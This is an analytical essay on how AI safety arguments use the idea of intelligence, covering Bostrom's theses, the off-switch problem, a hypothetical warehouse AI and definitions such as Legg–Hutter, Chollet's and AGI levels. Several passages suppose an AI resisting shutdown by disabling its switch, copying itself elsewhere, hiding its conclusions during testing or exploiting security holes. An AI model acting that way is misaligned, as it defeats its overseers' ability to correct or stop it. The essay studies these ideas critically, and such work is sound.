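# The concept of intelligence in AI safety arguments, and what it allows us to predict about superintelligent AI

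## What does "a sufficiently intelligent AI will realise" assume?

Many arguments about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) depend on a prediction that a very capable system would realise something, such as that people can switch it off or that its goals are morally wrong, and would then act accordingly. Writers who want to halt AI development and writers who think there is little to fear both make predictions of this kind, and both base them mainly on the system being intelligent.

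For example, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) wrote in *Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence* that we probably don't need to worry about an AI trying to keep us from its off-switch until it knows that it has one and that pressing it will prevent the AI from achieving its other goals. Yudkowsky treats this knowledge as a special case of "big-picture strategic awareness", roughly an understanding of one's place in the wider world, which an AI might gain by learning many facts about many fields.

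Yudkowsky claims here that an AI needs the knowledge in order to resist. The familiar prediction is that a sufficiently intelligent AI will gain the knowledge, and that an AI with the knowledge will resist. Neither step follows from the note, and each needs its own premises.

### Superintelligence, goals and means

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better ones, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He added that the machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good's definition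 guarantees that the machine could design its successors. His prediction also assumes that it would, which he didn't argue for, although he did list docility as a separate condition.

The usual modern term, "superintelligence", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) applies it to any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. His earlier definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, included "general wisdom and social skills" among the fields in which such an intellect outdoes the best human brains.

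Bostrom also distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help achieve a final one. For someone who wants to see Venice, buying a train ticket is an instrumental goal. The philosopher John Danaher noted in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) that Bostrom's book never quite defines final goals. Danaher took them to be the goals to which everything else the agent does is tailored, and read Bostrom as supposing that a superintelligent AI *could* have final goals that are stable and overwhelming. An AI whose aims shift with the conversation would fit this scheme less well.

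Two theses about goals from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) recur throughout the debate. By "intelligence" he means something like skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning, or instrumental intelligence for short. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any level of this intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a superintelligence could care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. The thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom points out that it does not imply that giving an AI a chosen goal is easy in practice.

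According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some instrumental goals help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's examples include staying in existence and acquiring resources. He doesn't call these "drives" because we wouldn't normally say that people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, even though many have good reason to do it.

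We can sometimes predict what an AI will do without relying on its intelligence. Bostrom notes that if engineers can reliably give an AI a particular goal, we can predict that it will pursue that goal, and that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit the motives of its original. When we lack such knowledge, we can instead make inferences from convergent instrumental reasons. Bostrom thinks these inferences become more useful as the agent becomes more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the true instrumental reasons for its actions, and this is the defensible part of the "will realise" prediction.

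### The same form, opposite strategies

Very different advice can hang on a prediction of this form, depending on what one supposes that the AI will realise.

| The AI will realise | Strategy that people draw from it | What "intelligent" has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| that power is useful | Do not build it | Finding means to given ends |
| that its goals are immoral | No need to worry | Moral insight |
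| what we meant | No need for exact instructions | Understanding of human intentions |
| that cooperation pays | Bargain with it | Foresight about how others will respond |

A single AI could realise all four things, so the predictions do not strictly contradict one another. But the strategies cannot all be right, and anyone who accepts one prediction "because the AI will be so intelligent" needs a reason besides intelligence to reject the others. The same foresight can also lead an AI first to cooperate with people and later to harm them. Suppose an AI whose final goal is to calculate digits of pi cooperates because it expects this to help. Once it expects to get more digits by destroying the human species, Bostrom writes, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn".

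Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, offer some evidence of how often people who discuss AI risk reason in this way. They studied the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews with researchers, executives and other public figures. They used language models to break each guest's argument into premises, supply the unstated premises that the conclusion needed, and sort the results into recurring lines of argument. The counts are a rough guide, because the guests are not a random sample of experts and the unstated premises are reconstructions.

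In the September 2026 revision of the study, 64 chains of reasoning about extinction risk concern whether anyone can engineer an AI's motives and keep it under control. In fourteen of them, twelve speakers argued that a vastly more capable AI would displace humanity, often because it would pursue instrumental goals such as self-preservation. In six more, speakers concluded from the gap in intelligence that an AI could predict and exploit people, who could not control it. On the hopeful side, four speakers argued that any AI intelligent enough to destroy the world would also be intelligent enough to think about ethics and what people value. One speaker found it contradictory to imagine an AI smart enough to cure cancer but too stupid to see that the goal excludes killing everyone.

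That makes 25 of the 64 chains, so the step is common, although this count is generous. Truong and colleagues did not code "will realise" steps as a category, and the arguments from an intelligence gap are more about what an AI could do to people than about what it would work out. A fair part of the opposition has noticed the step, as another nine chains are arguments against the link between intelligence and danger. In six of these, the human taste for dominance comes from natural selection, which AI has not undergone, and in the other three the risk comes from loss of control.

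Truong and colleagues looked for the earliest point at which an optimist's and a pessimist's chains of premises conflict. In the revised version of their study, which draws on more conclusions, forecasts and causal claims appear at these points more often than their share of the premises would suggest, by about 15 and 12 percentage points. The "will realise" sentence fits this pattern fairly well, since it is a forecast that contains a causal claim. Definitions appear about as often as their share would suggest, whereas in the first version, from December 2025, they supplied 17% of these points despite making up under 4% of the premises. Definitions may still cause some of the disputes, because speakers in the first version left about half of their definitional premises unstated, and two people who never say what they mean by "intelligent" will appear to disagree about what happens next.

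### Six assumptions

The general form of the prediction is that a sufficiently intelligent AI will realise X and, usually by implication, act on it. For this to be true and useful for planning, six assumptions must hold, concerning truth, access, ability, attention, motivation and timing. A hypothetical AI that runs a chain of warehouses can illustrate each of them. Its final goal is to dispatch as many parcels as possible, and its engineers keep an off-switch in a control room.

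The claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI will realise that X assumes that X is true or, if X is practical advice, that following it serves the AI's goals. The word "realise" makes this assumption easy to miss, because nobody can realise something false, so a writer who uses it has granted X without arguing for it. An AI whose goal is to send out parcels would usually send out fewer if it were switched off. An agent with a goal about the future can generally do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, which is Bostrom's argument for self-preservation as an instrumental goal. But suppose the engineers switch the AI off only to install a faster system with the same goal. Shutdown then gets more parcels out, and the more intelligent the AI is, the more likely it is to see this and leave the switch alone. Bostrom also observes that software able to copy itself need not place much value on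 the survival of any one copy.

*Access.* The AI needs evidence for X and enough computing power to draw the conclusion. If the warehouse system receives only parcel weights and conveyor speeds, it has very little from which to infer that there is a switch in a control room. It might notice gaps in its own records and suspect that something interrupts it, but even a very intelligent system could infer little more from that data. A language model has more evidence, because people have written a great deal about switching off computers and it was trained on much of that writing. It can easily learn the general facts this way, but it is an open question what it can learn about its own installation.

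The claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI will realise X assumes that intelligence includes the particular skill that realising X requires. In the off-switch case, the AI must model itself as an object in the world that other agents can affect, and then reason from ends to means. That seems a modest requirement, but a system can be excellent at routing parcels and still fail to meet it. Bostrom allows that an agent could be superintelligent without full instrumental rationality in every domain. The assumption is harder to justify when X is a moral or evaluative truth. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks the man is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, and says only that such a man could still be highly intelligent in the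 instrumental sense. If so, we can't infer moral insight from skill at planning alone.

*Attention.* The claim assumes that the AI will connect the relevant facts, which it may fail to do even if it knows them all. Someone may know that her passport expires in March and that she flies in April, but connect the two facts only at the airport. The warehouse AI may likewise have a floor plan with the switch marked on it and never work out how the switch affects its deliveries, because nothing in its work prompts it to. Thinking takes time and computation, and in the standard formal models that Bostrom describes, information has no value to an agent if it will never affect any of the agent's decisions. An agent that has never come close to being shut down may therefore have no reason to look into the matter. Asking the AI whether a shutdown would hurt its deliveries does not test this assumption,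 because a correct answer shows only that the AI can reach the conclusion when someone else raises the subject.

The argument also assumes that the AI will be motivated to act on what it has realised. This is easier to justify for the off-switch prediction than for some of its rivals, because the AI already wants parcels delivered and the switch threatens deliveries. Anyone who predicts that the AI will realise its goals are immoral has to explain why the discovery would move an agent that so far cares only about parcels. Bostrom cites David Hume's view that belief alone cannot motivate action, but he argues that the orthogonality thesis could hold even if Hume is wrong, for instance if an agent's standing desires were strong enough to override any motivation its moral beliefs produced. The cancer example in the podcasts also leaves motivation unexplained, since the AI may understand exactly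 what its makers meant and still pursue the goal it has.

Even if the AI has a reason to resist being switched off, other reasons may outweigh it. For example, the engineers may have also managed to give it a strong final goal of obeying shutdown orders. Knowing that the AI has a motive to stay on also isn't enough to predict how it will act. It could disable the switch, copy itself elsewhere, or run the warehouses so well that nobody thinks of switching it off. Bostrom likewise says we can predict that an AI will pursue an instrumental value, but that it may do so through actions that would never occur to us.

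*Timing.* Finally, the realisation has to come at the right time relative to whatever event the strategy depends on. Suppose the engineers test the AI for six months and then hand over all their sites to it. If it works out the significance of the switch in the second month, they may catch it trying something and correct it, or it may hide what it has worked out. If it works this out in the eighth month, its behaviour during the tests was sincere but gave them no evidence of what it would do later. Timing matters for reassuring predictions too, because an AI that will one day see that its goals are wrong is no protection if it sees this after doing something irreversible.

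The probability that all six assumptions are true is the product of the probability of each one, given that the earlier ones are true. If each of these probabilities is 90%, the product is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. I would not put weight on that figure, and it can mislead in two ways.

The figure is only an illustration, and calculations like this can mislead. The links are not independent, since an AI with better general reasoning may also gather more evidence and consider more questions. Refuting the prediction also would not show that the switch is safe, because the AI may behave the same way for other reasons. If its training rewarded the warehouse AI for never leaving a shipment unfinished, it might work around a shutdown out of something like habit, without having realised anything.

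### How "sufficiently" can empty the prediction

If someone builds a very able AI that plainly fails to realise X, a defender of the prediction can reply that the system was not intelligent enough. That may be true. But if a defender can always give this reply, "sufficiently intelligent" means "intelligent enough to realise X", and the prediction is only that an AI intelligent enough to realise X will realise X. No possible AI could be a counterexample to that, so we learn nothing from it about any system that anyone might build.

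A parallel claim in chemistry, "a sufficiently strong acid will dissolve glass", is false because an acid's strength, as chemists measure it, doesn't determine whether it dissolves glass. Hydrochloric acid is strong, yet people keep it in glass bottles, while hydrofluoric acid is weak and dissolves them. We could make the claim true by calling an acid strong only if it dissolves glass, but then the word "strong" on a label wouldn't help anyone choose a bottle until the acid had been tested on glass.

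Yudkowsky's note calls an AI "sufficiently advanced" when it is smart enough that we need to start thinking about the difficulty under discussion. This is harmless as a label, because in the off-switch case he names the two pieces of knowledge that make an AI sufficiently advanced, and we can look for those. The label becomes a problem when people use it in place of evidence that a given system will reach that threshold.

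Truong and colleagues reconstruct an exchange between Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen from two separate interviews. In their summary, Yudkowsky holds that a sufficiently intelligent AI will prefer exploiting security holes to asking people to copy it, since asking is slow and might alert them. Andreessen holds that arguments for existential risk are unfalsifiable speculation. Truong and colleagues trace the disagreement partly to whether such arguments have testable content at all. Andreessen's objection is fair when "sufficiently" isn't tied to any measure. It is much weaker against the rest of Yudkowsky's argument, which names abilities such as decompiling code and finding security flaws, because evaluators can check a system for those. The claim about what the AI will *prefer* is harder to test.

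Bostrom writes in his abstract that agents with "a sufficient level of intelligence" *will* pursue similar intermediate goals, but his thesis is only that *many* intelligent agents are *likely* to pursue them. In the discussion that follows, he adds that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise an instrumental value, other things being equal. This graded version needs no threshold, and it has the merit that it could turn out false. But it doesn't imply that a sufficiently intelligent agent is almost certain to recognise the value, because a likelihood can keep rising without approaching certainty, say from 50% to 60% to 65% and on towards a ceiling of 70%. For the warehouse AI that sees only weights and speeds, the missing data set the ceiling, and better reasoning will not raise it.

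Definitions of superintelligence can also make these predictions empty. Yudkowsky's 2016 entry *Superintelligent* requires performance that is either far better than any human's or impossible to improve on, across *all* cognitive domains. If spotting threats to one's goals is a cognitive domain, a superintelligence is superb at it by definition. If moral inquiry is one too, or if we use Bostrom's older definition, which includes "general wisdom", the hopeful prediction is guaranteed in the same way. We learn nothing about machines from this, and we still have to ask whether the next system counts as superintelligent. A company could build one that outdoes every mathematician and programmer alive, and its engineers still couldn't tell from the definition whether it had noticed the switch.

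## What definitions of intelligence have been proposed?

Intelligence has no standard definition. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some 70 from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Several of these would settle a "will realise" prediction without any evidence about actual machines. The psychologist Cyril Burt described intelligence as "intellectual and not emotional or moral", which leaves out moral insight. Another psychologist, George Stoddard, counted "social value" among the marks of intelligent activity. The engineer Kevin Warwick defined intelligence as "the mental ability to sustain successful life", so an AI that let people switch it off might be unintelligent by definition.

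Arguments about advanced AI mostly rely on four narrower definitions of intelligence: how well a system achieves goals, how well it can steer events towards unlikely outcomes, how efficiently it learns new skills, and how closely it matches the range of human abilities.

We can compare these definitions by applying them to a hypothetical system that is superb at chess and chemistry. It receives board positions and descriptions of molecules, and returns moves and recipes for making compounds. Nothing in its data mentions computers, operators or the system itself. For each definition, we can ask whether this system counts as intelligent, and whether it follows that the system will realise that people can switch it off.

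### Success at achieving goals

Legg and Hutter thought that many of the definitions they had collected expressed the same idea in different words. They picked out three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an agent that interacts with an environment, it concerns the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They summarized these features as "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They wanted a definition that they could make mathematically exact and that fits any system, including machines quite unlike us. The formal version, the Legg–Hutter score, averages an agent's success over all computable environments.

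The summary doesn't mention learning or understanding. Legg and Hutter regard both as implicit in it, because they help an agent succeed in many environments. This is reasonable if the range is wide, since nobody could prepare an agent in advance for everything it might meet. The inference is weak if the range is narrow, because an agent may then need neither. For example, a program can play noughts and crosses perfectly by looking up each move in a table.

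The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a shorter version in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), where a machine is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. This definition does not require breadth. Russell presents it as the standard view in his field but thinks it a poor guide to building machines, because a machine that is good at pursuing the wrong objective is dangerous.

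In his two theses about goals, Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean the "capacity for instrumental reasoning". This definition is about reasoning, whereas Russell's and Legg and Hutter's are about results. Results also depend on an agent's means, so a brilliant planner with no way to act achieves very little, and a mediocre reasoner with a great deal of money may achieve a lot. Because realising something is a matter of reasoning, an agent's achievements are only indirect evidence that it has realised anything.

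By Russell's definition, the chess-and-chemistry system is highly intelligent if its objectives are to win games and make compounds. It would rate low by Legg and Hutter's definition, because two subjects are a narrow range. By Bostrom's, it is a strong instrumental reasoner in those two domains, and we don't know how well it reasons in others. None of these definitions lets us conclude that the system will realise people can switch it off, because it has no information that points to this.

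The prediction is more plausible for an agent that does well in very many environments. If people interrupt the agent's work in some of them, a high average score is evidence that it copes with interruption. But an agent can have a high average and still fail in a few environments. It could also cope without realising anything, for example by always working so fast that it has usually finished before anyone interrupts.

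### Steering towards unlikely outcomes

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed a measure of how well an agent achieves its preferences compared with chance. The calculation requires a ranking of the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and a way of counting those outcomes. We count the outcomes that the agent likes at least as much as the one it reached, then divide by the total. This gives the probability that a random choice would have done at least as well. The agent's "optimization power", in bits, is the base-two logarithm of one over that probability.

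Suppose the warehouse AI can choose from 1,024 delivery schedules and picks the fourth best by its own ranking. Four of the 1,024 schedules are at least as good as its choice, so a random pick would do at least as well with probability 1 in 256. Since 256 is 2⁸, the AI has exerted 8 bits of optimisation power. Picking the best schedule would have counted as 10 bits. Each additional bit halves the share of schedules that are at least as good as the AI's choice.

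This measure doesn't require a system to resemble a human mind, and it lets an observer treat very unlikely results as evidence that something is aiming at them. Yudkowsky adds that we should attribute preferences to a system only if doing so improves our predictions. If a coin always comes up heads, we gain nothing by supposing that it wants to. He defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" rather than the raw number of bits, and suggested elsewhere that efficiency could be measured by dividing optimisation power by the resources used.

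Commenters on *Measuring Optimization Power* raised some good objections. One imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now bring about more unlikely outcomes than Einstein can, because he can think of useful actions that would never occur to Einstein. But nobody would call him more intelligent, since his advantage comes from a piece of information that Einstein lacks. Another commenter described a vastly intelligent AI that has sensors but no means of affecting the outside world, so it can't steer outcomes however much it works out.

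A third commenter compared two tasks, each with an output of ten million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same. Only two of the 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible outputs qualify, so success counts for 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must encode a pleasant song. Far more outputs qualify, so success counts for fewer bits, even though this task is much harder than the first, which a few lines of code can solve. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because we see the solution at once, and that it would be harder than the second for somebody trying outputs blindly. He is right about blind search, but the example shows that the number of bits depends on how rare a result is, and we can't infer from it how much thinking the result took.

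Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a less technical version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers arguing against building superintelligence. They divide intelligence into two kinds of work, predicting the world and steering it. The division helps with claims about what an AI "will realise", because working out that there is an off-switch requires prediction, while doing something about it requires steering. An AI could be good at predicting without having any occasion to steer.

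If only one of 32 legal moves wins a chess game, a system that finds it has exerted 5 bits of optimisation power. By this measure, the chess-and-chemistry system is a powerful optimiser in both its domains, though it is not very "cross-domain". If we count only board positions as outcomes, games that people cut short are left out, so the system's score doesn't measure whether it avoids being switched off. We could include those games by listing every outcome twice, once with an interruption and once without. An agent that reliably reached the uninterrupted versions would then earn one extra bit. But we would have to watch it do this before awarding the bit, so the definition doesn't help us predict whether an agent will avoid interruption.

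### Efficiency at learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Chollet rejects performance as a measure of intelligence because developers can achieve high performance at any one task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He wanted a definition that could guide research and the design of tests, and doesn't claim that his is the one true definition.

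In simplified form, each task contributes the following to a system's score:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Chollet then weights each task by its value and averages over the chosen range of tasks. He defines the quantities using the lengths of computer programs. Prior knowledge is the share of the shortest program that performs the task well enough that the system already contains in some form when training starts. Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during training. Generalisation difficulty is the share of that shortest program that is still missing when the initial system is combined with the simplest program that fits the training examples.

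For example, suppose two systems reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both start with prior knowledge of 0.1. If the first needs experience of 0.2, it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2), or 2. If the second needs experience of 0.5, it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5), or 1. The first is twice as intelligent on this task, although an observer who saw only their final skill could not tell them apart.

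The formula includes difficulty because a rule that fits past examples may fail on new ones. Chollet gives the example of points on a line, each labeled true or false. The point at −0.75 is false and the point at 0.15 is true, so the simplest rule is that positive numbers are true. The next point, −0.1, is also true. The simplest rule gets it wrong, but a program that had stored both points and copied the label of the nearest one would get it right. A program may therefore need to keep information that seems useless at the time in order to handle new cases.

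Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of grids, before and after a change, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The test-taker gets three attempts, and only an exact answer counts. The puzzles require no language or schooling, only basic ideas about objects, goals, numbers and geometry, and Chollet reported that a typical person can solve most of them without practice.

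AI models have since become good at puzzles of this kind. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 85% of ARC-AGI-2, a later version of the test, for $1.87 per puzzle. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, which is like figuring out a new app without a tutorial. *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026) reported that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 scored below 1% at launch, while people scored 100%. Newer models have replaced all three, so these scores don't measure the best current systems.

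It is unclear how well either figure measures intelligence in Chollet's sense. An ARC score is the share of puzzles solved, not a ratio of skill to experience. Chollet also advised against using such a test on systems with more prior knowledge than it assumes, and language models have learned from a vast amount of text. The puzzles are new to the models, so the scores do reflect some ability to adapt. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests in this tradition may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle, and the large gap between two versions of the test makes that worry more credible.

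Chollet's definition leaves out much that matters for predicting behaviour. He assumes that the system tries to become skilled, and writes that "we do not attempt to model why". He also counts only the process that learns as intelligent, not the program it produces. A chatbot whose training has been frozen may therefore be a very capable product of intelligence but have little of its own, apart from what it can learn within a conversation. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) notes the same limit in a related measure of learning efficiency. A deployed system that has stopped learning has an efficiency of zero, but this doesn't mean that its intelligence is zero.

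*A Matter of Time* (2026) points out that an AI can acquire skill on a fixed test without doing anything to preserve itself. To compare AIs with living things, the paper proposes multiplying the skill a system gains per unit of resources used by how well it maintains the conditions for its own survival. This measure may suit biology, but it would be misleading in a debate about AI. A system that did nothing to survive would score close to zero however quickly it learned, so "intelligent AIs preserve themselves" would be true by definition.

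Under Chollet's definition, we can't judge the intelligence of the chess-and-chemistry system until we know how it acquired its skill. It is remarkably intelligent if it mastered chess after watching a dozen games, but it may not be intelligent at all if it needed millions of games or if its designers built the knowledge in. The off-switch prediction doesn't follow in either case, because even the most efficient learner needs something to learn from. The definition does support a modest prediction that researchers could test. If operators began to interrupt its games, an efficient learner would need fewer interruptions than an inefficient one to infer that something outside the game can stop it.

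### Matching the range of human abilities

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. The term needs a definition because writers use it for different levels of ability. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a definition that requires an AI to outdo the smartest humans at every cognitive skill, while other writers require only the level of an average person.

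Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, set out to give researchers and policymakers a common language. They rate a system on how well it performs and on how broad its abilities are. For performance they use five levels of AI:

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult
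- Expert: at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults
- Virtuoso: at or above the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than every human

A system counts as general if it reaches a given performance level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, and as narrow if it reaches that level only on a clearly limited set. A "Competent AGI" would match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to treating generality as all or nothing and instead propose five levels of it.

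The definition from Morris and colleagues comes closer to requiring self-knowledge than any other here. It calls "metacognitive" abilities key prerequisites for generality. Examples include learning new skills, modelling other minds and knowing when to ask for help, which includes awareness of the limits of one's own abilities. An AI with that awareness might know it is bad at reading handwriting but know nothing about the machines it runs on. Morris and colleagues also put autonomy on a separate scale, because people can decide to give a very capable system little freedom to act.

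*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Marcus and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed profile. It defines AGI as a system that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". It uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research with ability tests, to divide human cognition into ten abilities. Each ability is worth 10%, and a system that scores 100% in total counts as AGI.

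| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

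In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still gave scores for only these two models, so the totals no longer describe the best AI. The scale also has a ceiling, since GPT-5 already got the full 10% for mathematics and a model that could prove famous open conjectures would score no higher.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, since an AI that scored 90% overall but zero on storing memories would have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also objects that a simple average lets strengths hide missing abilities. The problem is worse for the off-switch prediction, because planning carries only 1% of the total and reasoning about other minds 2%, so an AI could score zero on both and still get 97% overall. Yet these are the abilities an AI would most need to work out that its operators might shut it down and what that would mean for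 its plans.

The same paper lists other kinds of AI that may arrive before or after AGI. One is "Self-Sustaining AI", which can operate indefinitely without help, acquire resources and defend its existence. Hendrycks and colleagues thus treat self-preservation as a separate capability that a system meeting their definition of AGI may lack. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind's follow-up to its work on levels of AGI, also bases its measure on a list of human cognitive abilities.

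*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), also compares AI systems with people. It uses AGI for a system about as intelligent as the median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) for one with "superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity". The paper, whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter, is inspired by the Legg–Hutter score but does not try to calculate it for real systems.

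Genewein and colleagues require far more of an ASI than outperforming any single human. In their thought experiment, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts work on a single problem for ten years. An ASI would reliably outperform this group, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts may use only the technology and knowledge of 2010, because otherwise they might build an ASI first and let it solve the problem. Genewein and colleagues still insist that an ASI would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

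They also allow that one ASI may consist of millions of copies working in parallel. This makes "it will realise" less definite than it sounds, because one copy may draw a conclusion that never reaches the others. Whether it reaches them would depend largely on how freely the copies share what they learn.

Under these definitions, the chess-and-chemistry system is not generally intelligent. Morris and colleagues would presumably classify it as "Superhuman Narrow AI", as they do the chess program Stockfish. It would score almost nothing on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, because chemistry is one part of the 2% for science and chess skill is at best some evidence of planning. Genewein and colleagues explicitly say that a system that is superhuman in a single domain is not an ASI, and a second domain would hardly change that.

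The answer is less obvious for a system that scores 100% under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition but has no information about its own operation. It would know what well-educated adults know, including that computers have off-switches, and it could plan and reason about other people's intentions. If somebody told it that it was a program on a company's computers, it could easily infer the rest. But none of the ten abilities covers knowledge of one's own situation, so a full score doesn't guarantee that it knows it is such a program. An ASI would be even better at the inference, but it would still need to be told that fact or have evidence for it.

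### The history of the word

The philosopher Stephen Cave argues in *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020) that the concept of intelligence is value-laden, because people have long used it to justify hierarchies. Defenders of patriarchy, colonial rule and scientific racism claimed that the groups in power were more intelligent and therefore entitled to dominate. Cave thinks this legacy still affects debates about AI, and in particular that people who equate intelligence with dominance will readily fear that a superintelligent machine would dominate us.

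This history plausibly explains why some predictions seem to need no argument. If "more intelligent" already suggests "fit to rule", few people will ask why an intelligent machine would want power. The history is equally a reason to be careful with hopeful predictions, because a word used as high praise can also suggest wisdom and good character.

But the origin of a fear doesn't show that the fear is mistaken. Legg and Hutter's definition does not rank groups of people or give anyone a right to rule, and an AI that achieved its goals in a very wide range of environments could be dangerous regardless of what colonial administrators believed. To assess that danger, we need to know what the AI can do and what goals it pursues.

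Cave's criticism is stronger when applied to the choice of what to measure. Chollet calls the weights on his tasks subjective. Morris and colleagues want tests to consist of tasks that people value, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are in English and not culturally neutral. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) describes the work of Morris and colleagues as "purportedly deflationary", meaning that the work claims to offer only a shared language for comparing systems. Even a shared language needs a list of tasks, and whoever writes the list decides which abilities count as intelligence. This matters for "will realise" predictions because a high score doesn't support predictions about abilities that are not on the list.

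### Which assumptions do the definitions supply?

None of the definitions makes the predicted conclusion true, but they differ in what they imply about motivation. An agent that scores well at achieving goals, or at steering towards outcomes it prefers, acts on its preferences. If it knows that a shutdown would frustrate its goal, we have some reason to expect it to act on that knowledge. The definitions based on learning and on human abilities give no such reason, because they leave open what the system pursues, if it pursues anything. None of the definitions implies a motive to act on a conclusion such as "my goals are immoral". The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon use a broader notion of general intelligence that includes the ability to reflect on one's goals, but an agent may have that ability and not change its goals.

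Speed appears in two of the human comparisons, as one of the ten abilities and as an ASI's tenfold advantage. An AI that thinks faster would reach every conclusion sooner, but we can't tell from its speed whether it will reach a particular conclusion before or after its engineers finish testing it.

In the table, "partly" means that the definition makes the assumption more likely without guaranteeing it.

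| What "intelligent" means | Truth | Access | Ability | Attention | Motivation | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieves goals in many environments | No | No | Partly | Partly, if missing the point would lower its score | Partly, if the conclusion bears on its goals | No |
| Steers efficiently in many domains | No | No | Partly | Partly, if missing the point would spoil the outcome | Partly, if the conclusion bears on its preferences | No |
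| Learns new skills efficiently | No | No | Partly, once it has evidence | No | No | No |
| Matches a well-educated adult | No | Partly: general facts, but not its own situation | Mostly | No | No | No |
| Outperforms large groups of experts | No | Partly: general facts, but not its own situation | Yes, for nearly all questions that people work on | No | No | Partly: it thinks faster |

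## Would the most intelligent agent in formal theory realise everything that matters?

Legg and Hutter turned their verbal definition of intelligence into a formula that gives every possible agent a score. Hutter had already described an agent, AIXI, that gets the highest possible score. AIXI is therefore a good test for "will realise" predictions. Nobody can object that it isn't intelligent enough, so if intelligence alone guaranteed that an agent would realise X, AIXI would realise X.

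### The score and the agent that maximises it

The formula, from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π), summed over all computable environments μ

Here π is the agent's policy, the rule that determines what it does after any possible history. An environment μ is anything that takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, provided that a computer program could do the same. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long counts 1,024 times as much as one whose shortest program is 20 bits long.

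This means that an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in simple environments, those with a complexity of at most 100 bits. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments are more complex than that. An agent could therefore fail in most environments and still score very well.

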